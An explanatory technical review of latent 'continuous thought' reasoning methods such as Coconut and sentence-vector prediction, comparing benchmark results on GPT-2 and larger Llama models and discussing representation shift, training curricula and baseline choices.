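# Do latent reasoning methods developed on GPT-2 still work on large pretrained language models?

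## What continuous-thought training is and what can shift when a model grows

In latent reasoning, a language model carries its intermediate steps as vectors (lists of numbers) that it feeds back into itself, and it uses words only for the answer. Ordinarily, a model writes these steps as text and continues from that text. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Most of the paper's experiments used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards.

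Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), who also worked with GPT-2, warned in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence* that for models with billions of parameters and far more training, "stable adaptation under greater distribution shifts could be more difficult". A distribution shift is a mismatch between the inputs a model learned from and those it receives later. The term can refer to two different mismatches here, and telling them apart requires knowing what goes into a language model at each position.

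### How words carry the working

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, gave GPT-2 a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. For every token x the model stores a vector e(x), the token's embedding, which in the smallest GPT-2 is a list of 768 numbers. The embeddings of the text so far enter at the bottom of a stack of layers, twelve in that model. Each layer revises the vector at each position, using the vectors at earlier positions as well. What comes out at the top at position t is the last hidden state, h_t. An output layer, the matrix W, turns h_t into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

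    p(next token) = softmax(W h_t)

The program picks a token from these probabilities, looks up its embedding, places that embedding at position t+1, and repeats the process. Pretraining adjusts the parameters until the probabilities fit a very large body of text.

The chosen token is a bottleneck in this loop. The hidden state is 768 numbers, but a choice of one token out of 50,257 carries less than 16 bits. Later positions can also use the internal vectors at earlier positions, layer by layer, but what the top layers computed at position t reaches the bottom layers at position t+1 only through the chosen token.

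Explicit chain of thought (CoT) puts that loop to work. Hao and colleagues give an example from GSM8k, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. John cuts his grass to 2 inches. It grows half an inch a month, he cuts it back when it reaches 4 inches, and each cut costs $100. How much does he pay per year? The written trace has four steps:

1. 4 − 2 = 2 (inches of growth between cuts)
2. 2 / 0.5 = 4 (months between cuts)
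3. 12 / 4 = 3 (cuts a year)
4. 100 × 3 = 300 (dollars a year)

The training data contain only the equations, without the notes in brackets. Once the model has written the 4 in the second step, it can use that 4 as an input to the third step and process it through all twelve layers. A model that must answer immediately has to get from the question to 300 without writing any intermediate results.

### What a continuous thought replaces

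Coconut changes the input at the next position. Where an ordinary model converts h_t into a word and feeds in that word's embedding, Coconut skips the conversion and feeds in h_t itself:

    written step:         e(x_1), ..., e(x_t), e(x_(t+1))
    continuous thought:   e(x_1), ..., e(x_t), h_t

This works mechanically because the two vectors have the same length. A final normalisation step also keeps the hidden state's values from growing too large.

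In the lawn problem, the question is followed by a marker token that opens the latent mode. The hidden state at the marker becomes the next input, the hidden state that results becomes the input after that, and so on. A second marker then closes the latent mode, and the model writes 300 without writing any of the four equations. In the GPT-2 set-up, Hao and colleagues use six continuous thoughts for every GSM8k problem, however many steps its written solution has, so the equations do not each have their own vector.

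Training follows a curriculum that replaces written reasoning steps with continuous thoughts a few at a time. The training signal comes entirely from the text that follows the thoughts, so a continuous thought need not be a compressed copy of the equation it replaced; it only has to help the model predict that text. Because a vector can vary smoothly, unlike a choice of word, the error in the final answer can flow back through all the thoughts and adjust the parameters that produced them. Training this way is slower than training on written traces. With n continuous thoughts, each example takes n+1 sequential passes through the model, because each thought has to exist before the next can begin. A written trace is already in the training data, so the model can process it in one pass.

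Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, write the operation more generally as z_t = Φ(h_(t−1), p), where z_t is the vector that enters at position t, p is the probability distribution over next tokens, and Φ is a rule for building the input from h_(t−1) and p. Coconut uses the simplest rule, z_t = h_(t−1). Several later methods keep the recurrence but use a different Φ because of the first of the two shifts.

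### Representation shift and test-data shift

Representation shift is the difference between the token embeddings a model learned to take as input and the vectors that latent reasoning feeds it. During pretraining, every input to GPT-2 is one of 50,257 token embeddings, with a signal for its position added. Latent reasoning instead feeds in hidden states from the output end of the network, where the model uses them to score the next token. Liu and colleagues point out that the parameters never learned to handle hidden states as input.

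The size of the mismatch between h_t and the input embeddings may depend on the architecture. Some models use the same table of vectors for the embeddings and the output matrix W. Pretraining then pushes h_t to line up with the embeddings of likely next tokens, so the two kinds of vector are at least somewhat related. Meta's Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters share the table in this way. Llama 3.1 8B has two separate tables, and Liu and colleagues identify such models as particularly vulnerable to the mismatch.

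One proposed measure of how far a hidden state is from the model's usual inputs is its distance to the nearest weighted average of token embeddings. This measure is sensible but lenient. Pretraining feeds the model single embeddings, never averages of them, so a vector at distance zero could still be unlike anything the model has processed before.

More pretraining could make this worse because it tunes the layers more closely to one particular set of input vectors, so a method that then supplies different ones has more tuning to overcome. Hao and colleagues suggest this as a possible difficulty for larger models, and Hwang and colleagues hypothesise a similar widening gap for vectors that represent whole sentences. This could happen in two ways. Hidden states might drift further from the embeddings as pretraining continues, or the distance might stay the same while the model becomes less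 tolerant of it. Researchers could check the first possibility by measuring the vectors, but to check the second they would need to disturb the inputs and see how the model's performance changes.

The nearest controlled evidence on how well models tolerate changes to their parameters comes from outside latent reasoning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then disturbed their parameters, either by adding random noise of a fixed size or by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) at a fixed learning rate. The longer the pretraining, the more the same disturbance damaged the model's performance on general text. This is an analogy at best, because the study disturbed the parameters and not the inputs. Still, latent reasoning has to change the parameters to make hidden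 states usable as inputs, and if Springer and colleagues are right, that change does more damage in a heavily pretrained model. It is unclear how far the finding extends to larger models. In 7-billion-parameter models with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, they did not find that longer pretraining left the fine-tuned model worse overall.

Test-data shift, the better-known kind, is the difference between the problems a model was fine-tuned on and the problems it is tested on. It also affects models that write out every step. Representation shift is present even when a test problem exactly copies a training problem, because the vector is still unfamiliar. The warning from Hwang and colleagues about extensively pretrained models concerns representation shift. A method could handle representation shift well and still fail on new kinds of problem, or the reverse, so evidence about one kind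 of shift does not settle how the method handles the other.

### The base models

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 40 GB |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 40 GB |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 40 GB |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.23 billion | up to 9 trillion tokens |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | up to 9 trillion tokens |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion tokens |

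Some sources give the GPT-2 sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. These figures come from the original paper, and OpenAI later corrected them. From here on, "GPT-2" without a size means the small model.

Model size and amount of pretraining usually rise together, but between GPT-2 and Llama the pretraining text grew far more than the model. Llama 3.2 1B has ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. If a token averages about four bytes of English, GPT-2's 40 GB of training text is roughly 10 billion tokens, and Llama's is around 900 times larger. This ratio is rough because it counts each GPT-2 document once, and OpenAI did not disclose how long GPT-2 trained, as Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model card notes. Unlike GPT-2, the 1B and 3B Llama models also learned partly by imitating the outputs of larger Llama models, according to Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B* model card.

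So if latent reasoning helps GPT-2 more than it helps Llama, the comparison doesn't show whether the cause is size or pretraining. Radford and colleagues trained every size of GPT-2 on the same text, so the main difference within that family is size. The same is nearly true of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had much more pretraining. The models in the table don't allow a comparison that varies pretraining while holding size fixed. Springer and colleagues could make that comparison for their own question because the developers of some open models publish snapshots from partway through training.

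### The problems

| Dataset | Kind of problem | Training examples | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | Grade-school word problems | 385,620 (augmented) | 1,319 |
| ProntoQA | True-or-false deductions about made-up categories | 9,000 | 800 |
| ProsQA | A choice between two made-up categories | 17,886 | 500 |
| SVAMP | Elementary word problems with small variations | test only | 1,000 |
| GSM-Hard | GSM8k test problems with larger numbers | test only | 1,319 |
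| MultiArith | Multi-step arithmetic word problems | test only | 500 |

Most of the arithmetic experiments train on GSM8k-Aug, an enlarged version of the GSM8k training set that other researchers produced by prompting GPT-4. Its symbolic form reduces each solution to equations, as in the lawn problem, while its natural-language form also keeps the explanatory sentences. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 20 tokens per solution in the symbolic form and 49 in the natural-language form.

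For arithmetic, test-data shift usually means training on GSM8k-Aug and testing on SVAMP, GSM-Hard or MultiArith, all of which closely resemble GSM8k. One SVAMP problem describes 87 oranges in 93 groups and 290 bananas in 2 groups but asks only about the bananas, so the difficulty is in ignoring the oranges. GSM-Hard changes a problem about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs so that she bakes with 4,933,828 eggs a day, although the ducks lay only 16, and her daily income is −$9,867,630. The story no longer makes sense, but the sequence of operations is unchanged, so the new version mostly tests arithmetic with large numbers.

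MATH is a bigger step, with harder problems and much longer solutions. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) uses it with reasoning traces generated by the model being trained, which average about 350 tokens. The base models are the "Instruct" versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which were further trained to follow instructions.

The two logic datasets use nonsense words so that a model can't answer from what it learned in pretraining. A ProntoQA problem might say that Stella is a zumpus, that zumpuses are gorpuses, and so on for several links, then ask whether it is true that Stella is not floral. Hao and colleagues built ProsQA to require more searching. Its problems describe networks that average 23 names and 36 links, and might ask whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Many routes through each network don't lead to the answer, and the shortest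 correct route averages just under four links. Questions in both datasets have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

### Two yardsticks that can disagree

Judging a latent reasoning method takes two baselines, both fine-tuned from the same base model. CoT-SFT (the second part stands for supervised fine-tuning) learns to write the steps and then the answer. The no-CoT baseline learns to give the answer directly. From these come two measures:

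- **Gain over no-CoT** is latent reasoning accuracy minus no-CoT accuracy, in percentage points.
- **Share of CoT accuracy kept** is latent reasoning accuracy divided by CoT-SFT accuracy.

In an invented example, a small model scores 20% with no-CoT, 35% with latent reasoning and 50% with CoT-SFT, while a large model scores 60%, 68% and 80%. Latent reasoning's gain over no-CoT nearly halves, from 15 points to 8, but its share of the CoT-SFT score rises from 70% to 85%. Whether the method does better or worse on the large model therefore depends on which measure is used.

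The share of CoT accuracy retained makes a latent method look better on a strong base model. The large model keeps 75% of its CoT accuracy with no latent reasoning at all, so most of the 85% does not come from the method. The gain over no-CoT makes the method look worse, because the gap between no-CoT and CoT-SFT shrinks from 30 points to 20 on the large model, leaving less room for improvement. A smaller gain on a larger model is therefore weak evidence of representation shift on its own, because the larger model may simply need the intermediate steps less.

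## Coconut on GPT-2 and on Llama models up to 8 billion parameters

### How training removes the written steps

Coconut's curriculum first teaches a model to write out its reasoning in the ordinary way, then takes the written steps away from the front, one per stage. Hao and colleagues adapted it from an earlier method called iCoT, which deletes the steps a token at a time and puts nothing in their place. In Coconut a setting called c fixes how many continuous thoughts replace each deleted step, so at stage k the first k steps are gone and the model has k × c thoughts instead. The GPT-2 runs on GSM8k used c = 2. The lawn problem, with its four equations, goes through training like this:

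| Stage | Continuous thoughts | Text the model still learns to write | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all four equations, then the answer | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 100 × 3 = 300; answer | 3 |
| Final | 6 | answer | 35 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The final stage removes the remaining equations from solutions with more than three steps. In the lawn problem, it removes the fourth equation without adding new thoughts. Hao and colleagues also reset the optimizer, the part of the training program that tracks running averages of recent parameter updates, at each change of stage.

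At stage k the quantity that training minimises is

    L_k = − Σ_j log p(y_j | question, z_1, ..., z_(k×c), y_1, ..., y_(j−1))

where the z's are the continuous thoughts and the y's are the tokens of the remaining steps and the answer. The sum has no term for the question or for the thoughts, which is what Hao and colleagues mean when they say that they "mask the loss" there.

With six thoughts, each training example takes seven passes through the model, the last of which computes this loss. The program can store the results for earlier positions instead of recomputing them.

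For the two logic datasets, Hao and colleagues set c = 1 and used six stages after the initial one, because the longest solutions have six steps. Each stage lasted five epochs, except the last, which continued until epoch 50. The GPT-2 models therefore use six thoughts at test time on all three datasets. They also tried using a small classifier to determine when to end the latent reasoning, but it worked about as well as a fixed number of thoughts, so they kept the simpler method.

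Coconut needs its training curriculum. When Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 only on the final stage, it scored 14.4% on GSM8k, slightly worse than a model trained to answer without reasoning.

### Results on GPT-2

| GPT-2, accuracy (%) | No-CoT | Coconut | CoT-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 16.5 ± 0.5 | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 42.9 ± 0.2 |
| ProntoQA | 93.8 ± 0.7 | 99.8 ± 0.2 | 98.8 ± 0.8 |
| ProsQA | 76.7 ± 1.0 | 97.0 ± 0.3 | 77.5 ± 1.9 |

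On GSM8k, Coconut scores 17.6 percentage points higher than no-CoT and reaches 79% of the accuracy of CoT, which writes out the reasoning steps. Coconut is faster than CoT, taking 0.09 seconds per problem instead of 0.26 on the same GPU.

Coconut's lead over written reasoning is largest on ProsQA, at almost 20 points, but written reasoning is a weak baseline there, since it beats no reasoning by less than a point. Hao and colleagues attribute Coconut's lead to something like a breadth-first search within its thoughts, though whether the thoughts cause the lead at all is a separate question. On ProntoQA, the no-CoT model already scores 93.8%, so there was little left to gain.

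Other groups have closely reproduced Coconut's GPT-2 results. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) repeated the experiments with the original settings and obtained 34.2% on GSM8k, 99.9% on ProntoQA and 96.3% on ProsQA. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, got 33.1%, 99.0% and 98.0% on the same benchmarks.

### Instability at three thoughts per step

GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k rose each time Hao and colleagues raised c, from 0 to 1 and then to 2. At c = 3, accuracy dropped slightly and varied more from run to run. The training loss spiked when training added three thoughts at once, especially at the switch to the final stage. Hao and colleagues suggested adding thoughts one at a time and removing fewer words each time, but left this for later work.

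This instability occurred on the small model, which was pretrained on 40 GB of text, so unstable training alone doesn't show that a model is too large or too heavily pretrained for Coconut. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a worse failure with more thoughts, called latent collapse, in which the thoughts become nearly identical and accuracy falls as low as 12.5%. They compared Coconut with different numbers of thoughts on four arithmetic test sets, using GPT-2, so they scaled up the number of thoughts and not the size of the model. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites collapse as their explanation for Coconut's failure "at larger scale", which could be misread as referring to model size.

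Setting c = 3 does not always cause trouble. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports Coconut runs with three stages of removal and two to seven thoughts per stage, for totals of 6 to 21. Accuracy stayed between 31.3% and 33.5%, with the best score at three thoughts per stage. The extra thoughts had little effect on accuracy in these runs, but they cut Coconut's speed advantage from 3.1 times to 1.4 times.

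### The test on Llama 3B and 8B

An appendix to the November 2025 version of the Coconut paper reports what happened when Hao and colleagues trained two much larger models on GSM8k:

| GSM8k accuracy (%) | No-CoT | Coconut | Gain over no-CoT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16.5 | 34.1 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.0 | 31.7 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.2 | 43.6 | 1.4 |

Coconut's gain shrinks by two thirds from GPT-2 to the 3B Llama model and nearly vanishes on the 8B model. Coconut even scores slightly lower on the 3B model than on GPT-2, although the 3B model has about 26 times as many parameters and far more pretraining. Hao and colleagues describe the Llama gains as consistent but less pronounced. They suggest, without testing it, that the move to latent reasoning may be harder for larger models because these "have already undergone extensive language-focused pre-training". This explanation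 would fit either drifting hidden states or less tolerant layers.

The table is limited evidence about how well Coconut works on Llama models. The Llama runs used one thought per step (c = 1), which had done worse than two on GPT-2. They were also short, with three epochs in the initial stage and one in each later stage. Hao and colleagues don't give the number of later stages, but if there were four, as on GPT-2, the Llama models had seven epochs of training and GPT-2 had fifty. A large pretrained model usually needs fewer epochs of fine-tuning than a small one, so a shorter schedule can be reasonable, but the Llama models look undertrained. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the same 3B model to answer directly and got 38.3%, against the 26.0% in the appendix. Their score was also higher than the one Hao and colleagues got with Coconut on that model.

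The appendix has no error bars. The 8B model's gain of 1.4 points is about 18 of the 1,319 test problems. Treating the two 8B models' scores as independent samples gives a standard error of about 1.9 points for the difference, which is more than the gain. The true standard error is probably smaller because both models answered the same problems, but on GPT-2 the variation between training runs was around 1.5 points. The 8B result therefore doesn't show whether Coconut helped. The 3B model's gain of 5.7 points is about three standard errors from zero, so it is harder to attribute to the choice of test problems.

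Besides being smaller, the 3B model differs from the 8B model in using the same table for its embeddings and its output layer. This difference might account for some of the fall from 5.7 to 1.4.

The appendix gives no CoT-SFT score for the Llama models, which leaves open the possibility that large models need intermediate steps less. Wei and colleagues' results rule out that explanation, at least for GSM8k. They found that written steps improved accuracy over answering directly by 33 points on Llama 3.2 3B (71.5% against 38.3%) and 32 points on Llama 3.1 8B (71.7% against 39.5%), compared with 26 points on GPT-2 in Hao and colleagues' own runs. Coconut therefore had plenty of room to improve on the Llama models' no-CoT scores, but it improved on them only slightly.

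### Later runs on Llama 1B and 3B

Llama 3.2 1B is the smallest Llama model that researchers commonly use as a step up from GPT-2. Several groups have trained Coconut on it, and they disagree about how well the method works.

The highest figure, 45.3%, appears in Yerram and colleagues' comparison of methods. They state in a footnote that they took it from Shen and colleagues and did not run Coconut themselves. Shen and colleagues gave no Coconut result for Llama 1B in an earlier version of their paper, explaining that no public code was available. They included the 45.3% in the version they later published.

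Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained the model themselves and got 35.7%, which is 9.6 points lower. Their other reproductions were close to the published values, including no-CoT and CoT-SFT on the same Llama model, so a general problem with their set-up seems unlikely. They suspect that Shen and colleagues used different training settings. They trust their own number because it is close to the 31.7% that Hao and colleagues reported for the 3B model, but this is weak support because every score in that appendix is low for a 3B model. Better support comes from two groups that ran Coconut on the 1B model separately. Wei and colleagues got 33.2%, and Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, got 36.9%.

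| Reported by | Base model | No-CoT | Coconut | CoT-SFT | Gain (points) | Share of CoT kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-2 | 19.1 | 36.6 | 42.7 | 17.5 | 86% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8 | 33.2 | 58.4 | 4.4 | 57% |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | GPT-2 | 16.8 | 33.1 | 41.6 | 16.3 | 80% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 30.1 | 35.7 | 59.4 | 5.6 | 60% |
| Aichberger and Hochreiter | GPT-2 | 15.4 | 31.1 | 39.8 | 15.7 | 78% |
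| | Llama 3.2 1B | 23.9 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 13.0 | 75% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 36.2 | 41.3 | 66.9 | 5.1 | 62% |
| Shen and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9 | 45.3 | 61.6 | 14.4 | 74% |

Three of the four scores for Coconut on Llama 1B lie within four points of one another, and 45.3% is the outlier. Yerram and colleagues use 45.3%, while *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* uses 33.2%, so a new method that scored 40% on the 1B model would look worse than Coconut in the first paper and clearly better in the second. The disagreement is wider on MultiArith, where Yerram and colleagues list 90.1% for Coconut on Llama 1B and Wei and colleagues report 63.3%.

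In Wei and colleagues' runs, Coconut's absolute score fell when the model grew. GPT-2 got 36.6% on GSM8k and 83.5% on MultiArith. Llama 1B, ten times larger, got 33.2% and 63.3%, even though its no-CoT and CoT-SFT scores were higher than GPT-2's on both. This is worse than a shrinking gain, because even a method that made no use of the larger model's abilities would have been expected to keep the same score.

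Every group that tested Coconut on both GPT-2 and Llama found a smaller gain on Llama. Coconut also kept a smaller share of CoT accuracy on Llama, even though a strong base model usually inflates that share.

Aichberger and Hochreiter's runs are the most useful for comparing sizes, because they used the original GPT-2 recipe of three removal stages and c = 2 on all three models. The gain still fell to 5.1 points at 3B, close to the 5.7 that Hao and colleagues found with c = 1, although the two groups' baselines differed by ten points. So giving the Llama models only one thought per step doesn't fully explain the small gain at 3B. Longer latent reasoning didn't help either. Aichberger and Hochreiter tried one to seven removal stages on the 1B model, with up to fourteen thoughts, and three stages worked best.

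In their results, Coconut closes 64% of the gap between no-CoT and CoT-SFT on GPT-2, 52% on the 1B model, and 17% on the 3B model.

Aichberger and Hochreiter estimate errors of 0.4 points or less on these scores. They set aside 264 of the test problems to choose the best saved copy of each model, scored that copy, and repeated this with 16 different splits. The error bars therefore show how much the scores vary between splits, but not how much they would vary if the models were trained again from the start.

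Coconut's results also depend on how answers are scored. The figures above count only the model's most probable answer. Aichberger and Hochreiter also sampled eight answers per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them was right. By this measure, Coconut's gain over no-CoT is 11.7 points on GPT-2, 9.4 on the 1B model and 9.6 on the 3B model. Written reasoning's lead still grows, so Coconut closes only 30% of the gap between no-CoT and written reasoning at 3B, down from 49% on GPT-2. This decline is smaller than with single-answer scoring. On the 3B model, Coconut often seems to make the right answer more probable without making it the most probable one.

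Unlike the GSM8k results, the results on the logic datasets give no sign that the larger model has difficulty with continuous thoughts, so the evidence for a loss with scale comes from arithmetic. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's runs on Llama 1B, Coconut scored 97.6% on ProsQA, against 87.8% for no-CoT and 95.2% for CoT-SFT. The gain over no-CoT was 9.8 points, down from the 22.0 they found on GPT-2, but Coconut's own accuracy barely changed. The gain shrank because the no-CoT model improved, which left room for a gain of only about 12 points. On ProntoQA, the no-CoT Llama already scored 99.8% and Coconut scored 98.8%, so that dataset is no longer useful for comparing the methods.

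### What the later runs do to the pretraining explanation

If heavy pretraining were the whole problem, Coconut's gain should fall mostly between GPT-2 and Llama 1B, where the amount of pretraining text rises roughly 900-fold. It should hold fairly steady between the 1B and 3B Llama models, which had about the same amount. The runs of Wei and colleagues and of Dilgren and Wiegreffe fit the first half of this prediction, with gains that drop from about 17 points on GPT-2 to about 5 on the 1B model. Aichberger and Hochreiter's runs show nearly the reverse, with the gain falling 2.7 points from GPT-2 to the 1B model and 7.9 points from 1B to 3B. That would point to size, or to something that goes with size, more than to pretraining.

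The results conflict mostly because the baselines differ. The three groups' Coconut scores on the 1B model are similar, but Aichberger and Hochreiter's no-CoT model scored only 23.9%, while the others' scored 29% to 31%. If their baseline had scored 30%, their gain at 1B would have been about 7 points, and the pattern would look much more like the other groups'. Their CoT-SFT score on that model is also around ten points lower than the others', so their 1B baselines may have had too little training. I would not base a conclusion about pretraining on either version of the results.

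Training schedules also make it hard to compare Coconut across model sizes, because larger models are now normally trained for fewer epochs. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained GPT-2 on GSM8k for fifty epochs with c = 2, and Llama 1B for ten epochs with c = 1. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes Coconut runs on GPT-2 with 25 epochs of written reasoning followed by 25 of latent training. Its runs on a 1B Llama and a 4B Qwen model had 5 epochs of the first and 10 of the second, at a tenth of the learning rate. These choices are defensible, since large models fine-tune quickly and cost more to train, but they mean that the models in most comparisons across sizes also differ in how long they were trained.

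The curriculum itself may also be a cause, and iCoT provides some evidence for this. Like Coconut, iCoT removes written steps in stages, but it feeds the model only ordinary tokens, never hidden states, so representation shift cannot arise. On GPT-2, iCoT scores 30.1% on GSM8k, 11 points above the no-CoT baseline of Shen and colleagues. On Llama 1B, they found that it scores 19.0%, 12 points below no-CoT. Something in the gradual removal of steps evidently hurt the larger model.

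Shen and colleagues blame forgetting: a model that fails to learn one stage properly, or loses what it learned there, carries the error into all the later ones. The iCoT result shows that a method can do well on GPT-2 and fail on Llama for reasons unrelated to continuous thoughts. It doesn't prove that forgetting is the reason, since a badly chosen learning rate could produce the same numbers. Coconut scores at least 14 points higher than iCoT on the same 1B model. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that feeding back hidden states causes most of the damage, although the two methods remove the reasoning steps on different schedules.

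Worries about forgetting have also limited the evidence. Wei and colleagues say they built on a method without a curriculum because earlier work had reported forgetting in larger models, and their results for Llama 3B and 8B include no Coconut score.

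## Predicting sentence vectors with GPT-2 models of three sizes

In Hwang and colleagues' method, each vector represents one sentence of the reasoning, and a decoder can turn it back into words. Unlike Coconut, the method doesn't gradually remove written steps. They ran most of their experiments on GPT-2 Small and a few on GPT-2 Medium and Large. These three models differ in size but not in pretraining text, whereas the Coconut comparisons between GPT-2 and Llama change both.

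### Turning a sentence into a vector

The method builds three components from a fine-tuned GPT-2. An encoder turns text into one vector, its last hidden state at the final token. A decoder, which shares the encoder's parameters, generates a sentence from that vector. A latent model predicts the next sentence's vector from the question and the vectors so far.

There are two ways to train the encoder and decoder. Take the second equation of the lawn problem, 2 / 0.5 = 4:

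- For a **semantic embedding**, the encoder receives the equation itself and the decoder has to reproduce it, so the vector is a compressed copy.
- For a **contextual embedding**, the encoder receives the question and the first equation, and the decoder has to write the second. The vector therefore has to contain a prediction of the next step.

GPT-2 Small does both well. The decoder reproduced at least 98.5% of sentences exactly from semantic embeddings on every dataset. Hwang and colleagues tested contextual embeddings by having the model write out whole solutions. The model passed each step through a single vector before writing it, then added the text to the input. It scored 42.0% on GSM8K, against 43.4% for ordinary CoT-SFT, so passing each step through one vector lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

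They call these contextual embeddings Ctx-B. A variant, Ctx-C, adds a training term that pulls each contextual embedding towards the semantic embedding of the same step.

### Training the latent model

The latent model learns to continue a sequence of sentence vectors:

    ĥ_(t+1) = LAT(question, h_1, ..., h_t)

Here h_1 to h_t are the encoder's vectors for the correct solution, and ĥ_(t+1) is the predicted vector for the next sentence. A problem often has several valid next steps. If the model were trained to minimise the squared distance between ĥ_(t+1) and the correct vector, its best prediction would be the average of the vectors for those steps, which may not represent any of them.

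Hwang and colleagues instead pass the prediction to the decoder and score the words that come out. With s_(t+1) as the correct next sentence, the main part of the loss is

    L_CE = − Σ_t log p(s_(t+1) | DEC(ĥ_(t+1)))

This is the usual cross-entropy loss for text. The decoder is frozen, meaning that its parameters no longer change, so training can reduce the loss only by making the latent model produce vectors that this decoder turns into the right sentence. A second term compares vectors directly:

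    L_contrast = − Σ_t log [ exp(sim(ĥ_(t+1), h_(t+1)) / τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(ĥ_(t+1), h_j) / τ) ]

Here sim measures how similar two vectors are, and the constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. L_contrast is small when the prediction is closer to the correct vector than to the other vectors h_j. The total loss is L_CE + λ L_contrast, where λ sets the weight of L_contrast.

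Because the encoder can compute all the correct vectors in advance, each training example takes one pass through the latent model, whereas Coconut with n thoughts needs n+1. However, the latent model always continues from correct vectors in training, while at test time it may have to continue from its own imperfect predictions. The contrastive term is meant to make those predictions more like the correct vectors.

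The method also must handle representation shift, since the encoder's vectors are hidden states and not token embeddings. Unlike Coconut, it has small trainable layers between the encoder and the latent model, and between the latent model and the decoder, that can learn to convert one kind of vector to the other.

### Decoding every step or staying in vectors

Once the latent model has predicted a vector, there are two ways to produce the next input. In the discretized mode, the decoder writes the sentence and the encoder turns that sentence back into a vector:

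    h_(t+1) = E(D(ĥ_(t+1)))

In the continuous mode, the predicted vector goes straight back in, as in Coconut:

    h_(t+1) = ĥ_(t+1)

The continuous mode decodes only the answer. With R steps of L tokens each, the computation for attention (the operation by which each position uses earlier ones) grows roughly as L²R² for written reasoning, L²R + R² in the discretized mode, and R² in the continuous mode. The measured reduction is smaller because attention is only part of the total computation. On GSM8K, where a step averages six tokens, the continuous mode used 12.7 billion arithmetic operations per problem, compared with 21.5 billion for written reasoning.

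### Results on GPT-2 Small

Hwang and colleagues used GSM8K, ProsQA and two other datasets, CommonsenseQA and Blocksworld. CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions with five possible answers, such as why someone would take a bus to work. It has no written reasoning, so the team had GPT-4o write some for the 8,500 training questions. Each Blocksworld problem describes two arrangements of seven blocks, and the model must find the minimum number of moves between them, which takes about nine steps to work out. In all four datasets the test problems are of the same kind as the training problems, so the experiments don't measure how well the models do when the two differ.

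| GPT-2 Small, accuracy (%) | No-CoT | CoT-SFT | Coconut | Ctx-B, continuous | Ctx-C, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18.7 | 43.4 | 34.1 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| ProsQA | 76.7 | 77.5 | 97.0 | 92.6 | 81.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 23.3 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 37.0 | 35.5 |
| Blocksworld | 36.8 | 84.3 | 37.9 | 70.5 | 80.8 |

On GSM8K, Ctx-C scores 19.6 points above no-CoT and keeps 88% of CoT accuracy. Its lead over Coconut is less certain than it looks. The Coconut scores for GSM8K and ProsQA are probably copied from Hao and colleagues, who published identical scores with error bars. For their own models, Hwang and colleagues report the score of the saved copy that did best on the test set. They evaluated the GSM8K latent model every 10 epochs for 200 epochs. With 1,319 test problems, picking the best of those twenty scores could plausibly add a point or two by luck.

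The Blocksworld lead is too large for this to explain. Coconut scores only one point above no-CoT there, while Ctx-C comes within four points of written reasoning. Coconut can evidently fail on GPT-2 Small too, if the task or settings don't suit it. On ProsQA, Coconut is ahead, and Ctx-C scores 11 points below Ctx-B. Hwang and colleagues suggest that considering several routes at once helps on ProsQA, and that this is harder when training ties each vector to one sentence.

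The choice of embedding also affects how much decoding helps:

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K, discretized | GSM8K, continuous | Blocksworld, discretized | Blocksworld, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 38.9 | 29.6 | 32.9 | 30.8 |
| Ctx-B | 39.0 | 37.4 | 70.0 | 70.5 |
| Ctx-C | 37.1 | 38.3 | 76.3 | 80.8 |
| Semantic input, contextual output | 40.3 | 29.3 | 67.1 | 52.4 |

Semantic embeddings preserve sentences almost perfectly, but they work poorly for reasoning in vectors. A vector can hold everything in a sentence and still be hard to predict or compute with. On Blocksworld, reasoning with these embeddings does worse than answering directly.

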